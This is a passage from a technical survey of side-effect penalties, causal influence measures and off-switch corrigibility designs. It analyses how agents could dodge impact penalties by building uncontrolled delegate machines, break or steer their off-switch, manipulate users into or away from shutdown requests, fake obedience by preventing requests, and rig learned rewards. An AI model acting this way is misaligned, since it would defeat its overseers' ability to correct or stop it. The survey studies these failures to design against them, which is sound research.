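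| Method | Gridworlds passed, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 |
| Relative reachability, never having acted | 3 |
| Attainable utility, starting state | 3 |
| Attainable utility, never having acted | 4 |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | 4 |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, gains and losses | 5 |

They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. The baseline and the treatment of gains therefore seem to matter more than the choice between states and goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used SafeLife, a set of much larger grid-based worlds. A single auxiliary reward, which a neural network learned from random exploration, was enough to reduce side effects while keeping the agent competitive on its task. The paper warns that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values,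 and that some environments lack a no-op action.

We found few recent tests. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction but penalises only negative changes, which gives up the protection against agents that gain power. The most direct comparison is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but adjusts μ as the agent goes along:

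new μ = old μ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the last step did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The test used a 10 × 12 grid in which wildlife density rose and fell over a 50-step cycle. Over five runs of 1,000 steps, the agent did harm on 22.5% of steps and earned a total reward of 62 with a fixed μ, compared with 22.9% and 70 with the adjusted μ.

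The improvement depends on someone telling the controller after each step whether the agent did harm, and impact penalties exist largely because designers can't list every harm in advance. The no-op is also questionable in this test because the experiment counts harm by the number of animals in the square where the agent ends up, which seems to make staying put harmful if animals appear there. That may partly explain why, in a 70-step comparison during the dense season, the agent with a fixed μ waited longer but did more harm (88 against 61).

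Evaluators of agents built on language models have tended to check whether actions were authorised, rather than compare them with doing nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked each action for authorisation. The agents did something unauthorised in 15.2% of runs, and in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. A comparison with a no-op would have trouble distinguishing authorised from unauthorised actions, since an email to the right person and the same email to the wrong person may be equally far from sending nothing. But the authorisation check needs a separate rule for every task, which a general impact penalty was supposed to avoid.

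### Blame for what other people do

Turner describes a dilemma in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. If a measure counts every effect on the world, the agent has a reason to stop other people from having effects, which Turner calls "clinginess". If the measure leaves out other people's effects, the agent has a reason to get them to cause effects that would count against it if it caused them itself.

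Suppose a colleague throws out a vase with probability 0.3 if the agent has moved it to her desk, and 0.1 if it hasn't. The graph is

agent moves vase → colleague's choice → vase

If her choice comes after the agent's action, the agent's influence on the vase is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If she had already decided, her choice would be part of the settled state and the agent's influence would be zero. An MDP includes her later choices in the transition function, so they always come after the action. A stepwise baseline without rollouts misses her reaction if it comes a step later, but a rollout that models her behaviour recovers the 0.2.

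Keeping the colleague's actual choice fixed in both worlds doesn't reliably excuse the agent for what she does, because the effect of her choice depends on what the agent did first. If she threw the vase out, she throws it out in the baseline too, and the agent is not penalized. But if she swept everything off her desk in a temper, the same sweep in the baseline leaves the vase safe on its shelf. The agent's influence is now 1, and the agent bears all the blame for her temper.

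Letting a person respond differently in each world creates its own problem when the baseline is the agent never having acted. If the agent saves a patient's life, everything the patient does afterwards differs from the baseline, in which she is dead. The agent could lower its penalty by keeping her from doing much.

The graph also can't distinguish a threat from a request. An agent that forces someone at gunpoint to smash a vase and one that pays a removal firm to take away an old sofa both act through another person's choice, and both make the outcome nearly certain. A designer who wants to penalise only the threat has to decide which ways of influencing people are acceptable, since the transition function doesn't specify this.

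Turner's answer is to measure changes in what the agent can achieve instead of effects on the world. Other people's actions then matter only if they change what the agent can achieve. This should reduce clinginess, but the measure could miss delegation. If an agent persuades a colleague to do something it could easily have done itself, what it can achieve may hardly change.

### Escaping the penalty by building another agent

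The delegate can also be a machine. Naiff and Goel consider penalties that depend on what the agent itself can do. They report that building a second agent can get around a penalty for gaining abilities, but not a penalty for losing them.

Suppose a mining agent could achieve 10 on each of its auxiliary goals. Buying a fleet of excavators would raise each value to 100, so by the attainable utility formula its penalty would be 90/10 = 9. If it instead builds an independent machine that owns the excavators, works on the mining task, and ignores the agent's orders, the agent's own values stay at 10 and its penalty is zero. This works only if the agent can't control the machine once the machine starts to act, because otherwise the machine's abilities would count as the agent's own. A limit on how much ability the agent can lose is harder to escape, since an agent that must keep its abilities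 gains nothing by giving them to something else.

The penalty misses the new machine's effects because it measures the agent's own ability, not because of an error of conditioning. Everything the machine does is a causal effect of building it, and a measure defined over the ore, the landscape or the local economy would register those effects.

### Where evidential dependence returns

In an MDP, the agent sees the full state, but real agents see only part of the world. *Towards a New Impact Measure* therefore defines attainable utility over histories of actions and observations, and uses the agent's model to predict what the agent will observe. If the model treats the action as evidence about something hidden, the penalty measures evidential dependence.

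Suppose the trading agent's purchases respond to the news through a component that does not appear in its recorded history. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 if the share price rises. A model that conditions on the action assigns this goal a value of 0.82 after a logged purchase and 0.18 after the no-op. The attainable utility penalty is then 0.64/0.18, or about 3.6, when it should be zero. Dividing by the no-op value, which is meant only to fix the units, makes the error more than five times larger.

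A different problem arises when people predict what the agent will do. For example, traders might buy on Friday because they expect the agent to buy on Monday. By Monday their buying is part of the state, so comparing the agent's action with the no-op attributes none of that buying to the agent. Starting the baseline before Friday doesn't necessarily help. In an MDP the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the traders can react to the agent's past purchases but not to the policy that will produce the next one, unless the designer adds that policy to the model as a separate variable. If the designer leaves Friday's buying out of the state and learns p from old records, the agent's purchase will appear to have raised the price.

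## Estimating influence from data

The stepwise penalties need a transition function, which nobody has for a city street or a financial market. A designer has to estimate it from records of what some agent did, and the estimate can be wrong even about the direction of an effect.

### A log that makes braking look dangerous

Suppose a company logs 10,000 driving situations. Hazards, such as a child running into the road, occur in 10% of them. The recorded driver brakes in 90% of hazards and in 5% of the other situations. In a hazard, an accident follows 20% of the time if the driver brakes and 60% of the time if the driver does not. Without a hazard there are no accidents.

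| | Situations | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, driver brakes | 900 | 180 |
| Hazard, driver doesn't brake | 100 | 60 |
| No hazard, driver brakes | 450 | 0 |
| No hazard, driver doesn't brake | 8,550 | 0 |

Accidents occur in 13.3% of the 1,350 situations where the driver brakes but only 0.7% of the 8,650 where the driver doesn't. A measure that conditions on the action makes braking look about 19 times as dangerous as not braking, and an agent penalised by it would learn not to brake. The adjustment formula instead weights hazards by their overall frequency, 0.1. The accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% if someone forces the driver to brake, and 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% if someone prevents it.

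This correction needs a column for hazards, which a log of pedal positions and collisions wouldn't have. Even with that column, the 6% comes from only 100 hazards in which the driver didn't brake, so its standard error is about half a percentage point. The estimate would be less precise for a driver who brakes more reliably. One who brakes in 99% of hazards would leave only ten such cases, and the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

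### Empowerment and information flow

The mutual information between braking and accidents in this log is 0.035 bits. Two alternatives from information theory are meant to count only the bits that the action causes.

In its original form, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, *empowerment* treats the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and the later state of the world as its output. A channel's capacity is the largest number of bits it can carry, over all ways of choosing the inputs. With S for the current state and S′ for the later one:

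Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | S = s)

A can also stand for a sequence of actions, with S′ as the state after the last one. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot in the middle of a long corridor that can step left, step right or stay has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of empowerment. Against the end wall it can reach only two squares, so it has 1 bit. With two moves from the middle it can reach five squares, which gives 2.32 bits.

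Because the formula takes the maximum over p(a), empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's habits. A driver who always brakes in hazards has the same empowerment over accidents as one who never does, about 0.12 bits during a hazard and zero otherwise. But the channel has to be causal. If it were estimated from the log of the practice account, the trading agent would wrongly appear to influence the share price.

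Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed *information flow* in 2008. It keeps the form of mutual information but replaces observing the action with setting it:

I(A → X) = Σ_a p(a) Σ_x P(x | do(a)) · log₂ [ P(x | do(a)) / Σ_a′ p(a′) P(x | do(a′)) ]

If p(a) is the driver's usual frequency of braking, the information flow from braking to accidents is about 0.003 bits, less than a tenth of the mutual information.

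Ay and Polani also allow the measurer to impose other variables, and the choice of variables can change the result completely. The flow from the near switch to the hallway lamp is zero, but it becomes 1 bit if the measurer also imposes the position of the far switch. For the perfect heating agent, imposing the weather reduces the flow from heater to temperature from 0.5 bits to zero, because in any given weather the agent always makes the same choice.

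Influence measured in bits also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the agent makes things better or worse. A faulty pedal that caused accidents at the same rates as a working one prevents them would get the same score. A designer who cares about the difference has to look at P(x | do(a)) itself.

### Causal action influence

The robot measure of Seitzer and colleagues is called *causal action influence*. For an object j and a state s, it is

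C_j(s) = I(S′_j; A | S = s) = average over a of D( P(S′_j | s, a) ‖ P(S′_j | s) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula measures how much knowing the action changes the prediction of where the object goes next, given the state.

It contains no do, but under its assumptions it doesn't need one. The robot's policy reads the state and nothing else, and variables within a time step don't affect each other, apart from the state's effect on the action. The only path from action to object that starts with an arrow into the action is then

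action ← current state → object's next state

Fixing the whole current state blocks that path, so any remaining dependence must come from the direct arrow from the action to the object.

The action also has to vary, because a dependence can appear only if at least two actions with different results have a positive probability. Finding a dependence under even one policy therefore proves control, but finding none proves the absence of control only if the policy gives every action a positive probability.

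Seitzer and colleagues draw actions uniformly at random, which is simpler than searching for the maximum that defines empowerment but understates the influence of rare, powerful actions. Suppose an agent has 100 actions and one of them deletes a database. Its empowerment over the database is 1 bit, while its causal action influence is 0.08 bits. The paper's estimator samples 64 actions, so it would miss the deletion 53% of the time and return zero.

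To estimate the measure, they trained a neural network to predict the object's next position from the state and the action, then compared its predictions for the sampled actions. They used a game about sliding an object along a line and a simulated robot arm to test how well the estimate identifies situations where the agent has influence. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a situation with influence scores higher than one without, so random guessing scores 0.5. "Precision" falls when false alarms are common.

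| Score used | Sliding game: ranking | Sliding game: precision | Robot arm: ranking | Robot arm: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Uncertainty about the object's next state | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights in a transformer network | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Whether the agent is touching the object | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

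The second row shows the harm of confusing unpredictability with influence. A designer who looked only at the ranking in the sliding game would have missed it. The results for the arm are slightly less certain than they look, because the true labels came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in one step.

The researchers then used the measure as a reward. An arm rewarded only for influence over the object learned to grasp it, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. When the researchers added the measure to the ordinary task reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster. These agents were seeking influence, so the experiments support the measure's accuracy more than its use as a penalty.

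This assumes that the recorded state is complete. If the driving log omits hazards, they confound the estimated effect of braking on accidents. Drawing actions at random inside the model doesn't remove the confounding, because the model was trained on data from a driver who could see the hazards. It would predict accident rates of 13.3% and 0.7%, giving a causal action influence of 0.053 bits, about seven times the correct 0.008.

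Training the model only on randomly chosen actions would avoid this. Seitzer and colleagues considered this to reduce a milder bias, but their models performed better with all the data. Using all the data was reasonable in a simulator that records everything, but when the recorded state is incomplete, a designer should prefer the random actions even if the model is somewhat less accurate. The measure also covers only one time step, so it misses an object that the robot moves by pushing another object into it.

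### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

A designer might get predictions from a sequence model, a network trained to predict the next item in a record. Language models are the best-known kind. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why such a model can reach false conclusions once it starts to act.

In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of what the expert chose and found, but the records don't include the prize's location. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always gets the prize. If the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is one half.

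The error comes from one factor in Bayes' rule. Write θ for the hidden facts, a for the action and o for what happens next. The first line is correct when an expert chose a knowing θ, and the second when the model chose a without knowing θ:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Ortega and colleagues use the term *self-delusion* for what happens when a model applies the first line to its own actions.

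A model trained on the driving log without the hazard column could brake by chance on an empty road. Two thirds of the times the recorded driver braked were during hazards, so the model would raise its probability of a hazard from 10% to 67%. If hazards persist and the recorded driver decided afresh each moment, the model would brake again with a probability of 0.62 instead of the correct 0.135. After braking a second time, it would put the probability of a hazard at 97%.

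Ortega and colleagues show the same thing with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model treats its own choice of machine as the expert's, that choice multiplies the odds that the machine is the best, relative to any one of the others, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out should cut those odds to a third, so the model ends up doubling the odds in favour of a machine that has just failed. In three runs of 20 rounds, the model that conditioned on its own actions settled on the best machine once and on a wrong one twice. The model that treated its actions as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

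The fix requires knowing the causal order. If the prize went into whichever box the player chose, the first model would be right to be certain. The problem mostly disappears when observations reveal the hidden facts, as a clear camera image of the road would. Otherwise, the model can learn from an expert who states the right action in situations the model's own actions have led to. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning this from old records alone as an open problem. Once the model departs from what the expert did in a record, the rest of that record no longer applies, and another record that starts with the model's action may come from a case with different hidden facts.

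### Tests on language models

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. They trained it on games in which experts open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten bits of the code never change, but the other five are different each time, and only the experts know them. The model learned to expect the lock to open after its own guesses, as it always did for the experts. The gap between its predictions and the truth, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 1.39. Further training on games the model had played itself reduced this to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training corrected its expectations much more than it improved its play.

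Douglas and colleagues also describe a version of the error that involves the agent's own future actions. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that copies winners will therefore usually start with a heart, although a player who will reliably pick diamonds should start with one. The model uses its first move as evidence about its later moves, as if a random player would make them. An influence measure that used such a model would underestimate what the agent could achieve by following a plan.

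The evidence from larger models is less direct. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, and then asked again, usually with advice. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, and 13.1% when it was visible. The first answer came from the model, so seeing it gave the model no new information about the city. Some of the difference could be a preference for consistency, but seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it.

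In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering did not. One plausible explanation is that mistakes are evidence of a careless author, who is likely to make more.

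A model can't treat its own words as interventions unless it can distinguish them from other people's. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants make this distinction at least implicitly. Their uncertainty about the next word is three to four times lower when they continue their own text than when they continue someone else's. Models trained only to predict text showed no such gap. But self-delusion would also make a model more confident after reading its own words, so the result doesn't show whether the models discount those words as evidence.

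A model can also treat text it didn't write as its own. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that added a sentence to each of 240 unfinished chains of reasoning. The sentence claimed that the model's second-choice action was correct. It shifted the model's preferred action, and comparisons with neutral sentences indicated that this was mainly because of its meaning. None of these experiments directly tests self-delusion, which would require varying a hidden common cause in a full-size language model.

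### Influence as the ability to avoid a bad outcome

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, deliberately separate influence from causal strength. They consider someone who has had a warning of a bad outcome and can change some variables before it happens. Let M be the chance of a good outcome if that person makes the best possible choice about every later variable. The *influence power* of a variable V is

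(the highest M from setting V to some value) − (the average M if V takes its natural value and the person observes it)

Their examples show how far this can differ from the average causal effect:

| Variable | Average causal effect | Influence power |
|---|---|---|
| The first link in a chain whose second link can also be set | 0.64 | 0 |
| A skin test before giving a drug | 0 | 0.16 |
| A factor that helps only alongside another, which it normally suppresses | 0 | 0.25 |
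| A factor that reveals a hidden condition | 0.08 | −0.15 |

A skin test for an allergy gene can improve recovery only by helping a doctor decide who should get a drug. Half of all patients have the gene, and the drug cures everyone without it and nobody with it. Without the drug, 40% of patients recover. A doctor who knows nothing about the patient should give the drug, and 50% recover. If the doctor always tests first, 68% recover, because the test identifies 90% of those with the gene. Patients would get the test 10% of the time anyway, so the baseline recovery rate is 51.8%, and always testing raises it by about 16 percentage points.

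The value in the last row is negative because setting a variable cuts it off from its causes. Once set, the factor no longer indicates whether the hidden condition is present. That information would help with a later choice, and losing it outweighs the small direct benefit of setting the factor.

Tao and colleagues separate the two ideas because ordinary measures of causal strength assume everything after the intervention unfolds by itself, whereas a person trying to avoid a disaster will keep making decisions. They also argue that people can decide well without a complete causal picture, and that a cause nobody can change is no use to them.

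This makes influence power a poor penalty for side effects. It gives zero to the first link in the chain, although an agent that changed only that link would shift the outcome by 0.64. It would also penalise an agent for running a harmless test. It is better suited to identifying which variables matter to someone with a particular goal.

To estimate it from records, the user has to know the order of the variables, and the records must include every common cause. The doctor may not know a new patient's genes, but the data behind the estimate must contain them. Tao and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to change, using three invented tasks and one based on coral reef data from Bermuda. The table gives success rates in per cent:

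| | Trader | Farmer | Doctor | Bermuda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 37.6 | 10.1 | 39.8 | 2.3 |
| Choose by correlation | 47.7 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 19.1 |
| Choose by causal effect | 51.1 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 69.6 |
| Choose by influence power | 60.9 | 63.9 | 65.3 | 75.2 |

The farmer's result depends on a single variable that every method found, so influence power offered no advantage. In the Bermuda task, changing every available variable achieved 72.7%, nearly as much as the more careful method.

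### Checking an influence measure

A designer can use the four checks below to test a measure before relying on it. The checks catch different errors, and the driving log illustrates the expected result of each.

The designer should replace the agent's choice with a coin flip in a small share of cases and log which ones. About 1,500 randomised driving situations, half of them with braking, would estimate the 4-point effect on accidents with a standard error of about 1 point. This experiment belongs in a simulator or on a closed track, because nobody should prevent braking in front of a real child. Outside those settings, the designer can randomise only between acceptable options, and the result applies only to situations where both options are acceptable. The agent may also undo a random action at its next opportunity, as a heating agent would, so the designer has to randomise its policy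 for a whole day to find out what it controls over that day.

A measure of influence should give zero for a variable that was fixed before the action, so such a variable can be used to test it. A good choice is whether a hazard was present just before the driver braked. In the ordinary log, a hazard was present in 67% of the situations where the driver braked and 1.2% of the others, so a measure that conditions on the action fails the test. In the randomised cases, both figures should be close to 10%. The variable has to share the suspected common causes, because an unrelated variable would pass even if the measure were faulty.

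Measures in bits are rarely exactly zero when estimated from a finite log, because chance patterns look like information. For two unrelated yes-or-no variables and 100 rows, the estimated mutual information averages about 0.007 bits, which is more than twice the true information flow from braking to accidents. The designer should shuffle the randomised actions many times, recompute the measure each time, and check that the real value isn't unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

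*The designer should also test a variable that the agent is known to control*, because a measure that always returned zero would pass the previous check. The best test is a variable that the agent holds steady, such as the temperature of the heated house, because conditioning fails to detect control in such cases. Brake lights would be too easy a test. The designer can also build an effect of known size into a simulator and see whether the measure recovers it.

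*Vary the policy.* The probability of an accident under do(brake) doesn't depend on how often the driver normally brakes, but the conditional probability does:

| Driver brakes in | Accidents after braking | Accidents without braking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of hazards, 5% of other situations | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% of hazards, 5% of other situations | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| 5% of all situations | 2.0% | 6.0% |

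If the estimated effect of an action changes like this from one policy to another, the estimate includes something besides the action's effect. The designer should compare effects for this check, not information flow in bits, because information flow is supposed to depend on how often the agent acts. The check also requires the surroundings to stay the same. If other drivers learn that a car rarely brakes and start keeping out of its way, the true effect of braking changes too.

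## Influence over the agent's own off switch and goals

An agent that can talk to the person holding its off switch can causally influence whether that person uses the switch. The agent can argue with them, distract them or break the switch. A designer usually can't remove this influence, so most work on the problem tries to remove the agent's reason for using it. The choice between conditioning and intervening then becomes part of the agent's own goals.

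Suppose a person can press a button that changes an AI's goal from a task, such as making paperclips, to shutting down. The agent values a full run of paperclips at 10 if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown at 1 if somebody does. If the chance of a press is ½, the agent's expected value is 5.5 if it leaves the button alone. Breaking the button guarantees it 10, so it does that instead.

### Counting only random presses

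Armstrong's original proposal adds two rare quantum events that nothing the agent does can affect. One presses the button whatever the person wants, and the other stops the button from working. The agent cares only about worlds in which one of these events happens. It values each action a at

q · E(u₁ | do(press), a) + (1 − q) · E(u₀ | do(no press), a)

Here u₁ is the shutdown goal, u₀ is the paperclip goal, and q is the fraction of the random events that are presses. The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor calls this a *causal counterfactual*, because the random event stops the person's wishes from affecting the button, as an intervention would. The gas in Armstrong and Levinstein's start signal served the same purpose. With q = ½, the agent expects 5.5 whether or not it argues with the person about the button, so it gains nothing by arguing.

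The objection is that the agent plans for events that almost never happen, and behaves as if a genuine press were impossible. People in those rare worlds also react to what they see. Suppose the person wants to press the button half the time and, when it doesn't work, pulls out the plug, which reduces the value of the paperclips to 0. In the worlds with a blocked button, the agent now expects a value of 5 instead of 10. If it persuades the person never to want a press, the expected value returns to 10. The agent therefore has a reason to manipulate the person again, even though it has no reason to influence the button.

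### Treating the chance of a press as fixed

The alternative is to let the agent think about genuine presses but adjust its utilities so that it treats their probability as fixed. This is the *evidential counterfactual*:

q · E(u₁ | press, a) + (1 − q) · E(u₀ | no press, a)

Now q is the chance of a press before the agent acts. The agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely, because q stays the same in the formula. But it can change what a press is evidence of.

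Suppose money is useful for both goals, q is ½, and a £1 lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning £100,000. The ticket returns 10p and so loses 90p on average. The agent buys one anyway and arranges for a press to happen if and only if the ticket wins. A press is now proof of a win, so the agent expects a gain of £99,999 given a press and a loss of £1 given no press. Because q is ½, it weights these equally and gets £49,999. The agent acts as if it had an even chance of winning, and would pay almost £50,000 for the ticket.

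This mistake doesn't arise in the causal version. If a random event presses the button, the ticket still has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so the agent expects to lose 90p under both do(press) and do(no press).

Armstrong separates two ways of affecting which goal applies. *Biasing* the outcome means changing the average chance of each goal, while *influencing* it means having any effect on it. If a person is equally likely to press the button or not, an agent that builds a robot to press it on a coin flip hasn't biased the outcome, but it has taken the decision away from the person. Armstrong initially misclassified his own proposals and corrected himself after an exchange with a commenter. The causal counterfactual is unbiased and uninfluenceable, and the evidential one is neither. In the causal version, a quantum event decides which goal counts, and the agent's action has no causal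 effect on that event. In the evidential version, the ordinary button still decides, and the agent can affect whether it is pressed.

### Adjusting the prior

Neither version lets the agent learn properly, because neither distinguishes finding out that the person intends to press from causing them to. Armstrong's repair allows the agent's probability for each goal to change with evidence but not, on average, with its own actions. After every action and observation, the agent computes

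p′(new) = p(new) + [ p′(old) − average of p(new) given the action ]

Here p is the ordinary probability that a goal is the right one, and p′ is the corrected probability the agent uses. The term in brackets cancels the bias. Suppose both goals start at 0.5, and the agent gives the person a persuasive talk about paperclips. Depending on how the person responds, p for the paperclip goal becomes 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance. The average is 0.7, so the correction is −0.2, and p′ becomes 0.7 or 0.3. The agent still learns from the response, but the talk no longer raises the paperclip goal's probability on average.

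If a large correction would push a probability below 0 or above 1, Armstrong chooses the valid probabilities closest to the corrected values that keep the right average. This solves the lottery problem. If a win selects one goal and a loss selects the other, the corrected agent pursues the first goal after a win and a nearly even mixture of the two after a loss. Its estimate of the chance of winning stays at one in a million throughout.

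The drawback is that the agent's goal can drift away from what people want. In the example, the person may now be 90% in favour of paperclips while the agent uses 70%. Armstrong replies that the agent will usually do better when people agree with its goal, so the gap gives it a reason not to steer them. He also accepts that the repair deals only with bias, so an agent can still replace the person's decision with a coin flip that has the same average.

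### Ignoring effects through one channel

A different approach is to name the route that the agent should ignore. Taylor formalised an idea of the machine learning researcher Chris Olah in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Let A be the agent's action, B the state of the button and C the final outcome. An agent that usually acts according to a distribution d evaluates an alternative d′ in three steps:

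1. Draw an action A from d, and let the button respond to it, using P(B | do(A)).
2. Draw a separate action A′ from d′.
3. Draw the outcome from P(C | do(A′), do(B)), and score it.

The button has already responded to the agent's usual behaviour, so the alternative gets no credit for changing it. A distribution d is a solution if no alternative scores better than d.

Taylor's example has four actions. The agent's score is the number of paperclips if the off switch is not pressed, and a measure of how well the agent shut down if it is. In the last column, the chance of a press is held fixed at p.

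| Action | Effect on the button | Score without a press | Score with a press | Score given p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No press | 0 | 10 | 10p |
| Press the button, then shut down | Press | 0 | 5 | 5p |
| Make 10 paperclips | Press | 10 | 0 | 10(1 − p) |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No press | 9 | 0 | 9(1 − p) |

An ordinary maximiser takes the button's response into account, so its scores for the four actions are 0, 5, 0 and 9, and it destroys the button. Under Taylor's objective, destroying the button is never best, because making 10 paperclips scores more whenever p is below 1. Pressing it is never best either, because shutting down at once scores more whenever p is above 0.

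No single action is a solution. If the agent always shuts down, the button is never pressed, so p = 0 and it should have made paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, the button is always pressed, so p = 1 and it should have shut down. The two actions score the same when 10p = 10(1 − p), which gives p = ½. Since the button is pressed only when the agent makes paperclips, the agent must make paperclips half the time and shut down the other half.

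This agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but by its own standard it always scores 0, not the 5 it calculates, because it makes no paperclips when the button isn't pressed and ignores the shutdown goal when it is. The objective removes the agent's reason to steer the button by making it wrong about how the button will respond.

In a ten-step version, the person presses the button after the eighth paperclip, and the agent can see the press. Taylor's post gives an even mixture of stopping after seven paperclips and stopping after eight as one solution, with a calculated score of 5. This isn't a solution, because an agent facing an even chance of a press can average 6. It makes eight paperclips and looks at the button, then shuts down for the last two steps if there was a press, scoring 2, or makes two more paperclips if there wasn't, scoring 10. Shutting down at once and making paperclips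 until it sees a press have equal calculated scores when the probability of a press is 5/9. In the solution, the agent therefore shuts down at once with probability 4/9 and otherwise makes paperclips until it sees a press. Its calculated score is then about 5.6 and its actual score about 1.1.

The objective also makes the agent ignore warnings. Suppose the button is pressed only if a coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin. A paperclip is worth 2 if there is a press, and a staple is worth 1 if there isn't. The agent should make a staple on tails, but it always makes a paperclip, because its calculation draws the press independently of the coin it saw. It averages 1 when it could average 1.5. Intervening on the button cuts the arrow from the coin to the button, so the agent can't use the coin to predict the press. With a real off switch, an agent may see clear signs that people are about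 to shut it down and still not treat them as a reason to stop what it is doing.

### Obedience under intervention

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, compares methods of this kind. *Utility indifference* gives the agent a finely tuned compensating reward when a shutdown instruction arrives. This removes the agent's incentive to control the instruction, but may leave it with no reason to maintain equipment it needs only during a shutdown, or to avoid building other agents that won't shut down. *Causal indifference* evaluates the agent's plans under an intervention on the instruction, which gives the agent a reason to prepare both for being told to shut down and for being told to continue. Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the person giving the instruction properly informed.

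The person's instruction is itself a variable that the agent can affect, so the definition of obedience has to allow for that. Carey requires that

P(the agent shuts down | do(request)) = 1

A weaker condition, obedience "on distribution", requires only that the agent shut down whenever it is actually asked to. An agent can meet this condition by preventing anyone from asking, and its log will contain no ignored requests. Testing for the stronger condition requires shutdown requests that the agent hasn't had a chance to prevent.

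One of Carey's examples is a chatbot whose user values the conversation with probability ½. A respectful policy does not influence the user and does as they ask. A manipulative policy gets the user to ask for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Both policies end the conversation for the same users and benefit users equally. But if an experimenter issues a shutdown request, the respectful chatbot stops and the manipulative one continues.

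Obeying shutdown requests isn't enough, because the agent could mislead people about whether to request a shutdown, or make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do serious harm. Carey therefore adds two conditions: the person requests a shutdown whenever one is needed, and shutting the agent down leaves the person, on average, no worse off than a neutral level. Together with obedience, these conditions guarantee that the agent won't harm the person in expectation.

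### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

A button selects one of two known goals. In many designs, the agent instead learns its goal from people while it acts, so it has more ways to influence what that goal will be. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that such a learning process should have.

Let h be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, R a reward function, and P(R | h) the probability the learning process gives to R after that history. Let μ stand for a possible environment. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some rule P(R | μ), which makes the reward function depend only on the environment, such that for every history

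P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns about its goal only by learning facts about the world. A process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with, and *unriggable* otherwise. Armstrong earlier called riggability "bias". His adjusted prior makes a process unriggable without making it uninfluenceable.

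The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. What kind of process this is depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable |
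| Separate answers, each equally likely to be banker or doctor | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

The middle case fails the stricter test when the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. In that world, the goal is banker if the mother's answer settles it and doctor if the father's does. No rule based on the environment alone can give both results, because the goal also depends on the choice of parent. The child's influence disappears only in the average, like the near switch's influence over the hallway lamp.

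In a chess example, a coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the reward so that it gets paid if the other side wins. The chance that the reward is for a white win is ½ either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps the reward and loses on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

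#### A claim about causal ordering

Uninfluenceability says where the reward function belongs in the causal ordering. In an influenceable process, it comes after the agent's policy:

policy → history → reward function

In an uninfluenceable process, it comes from the environment alone:

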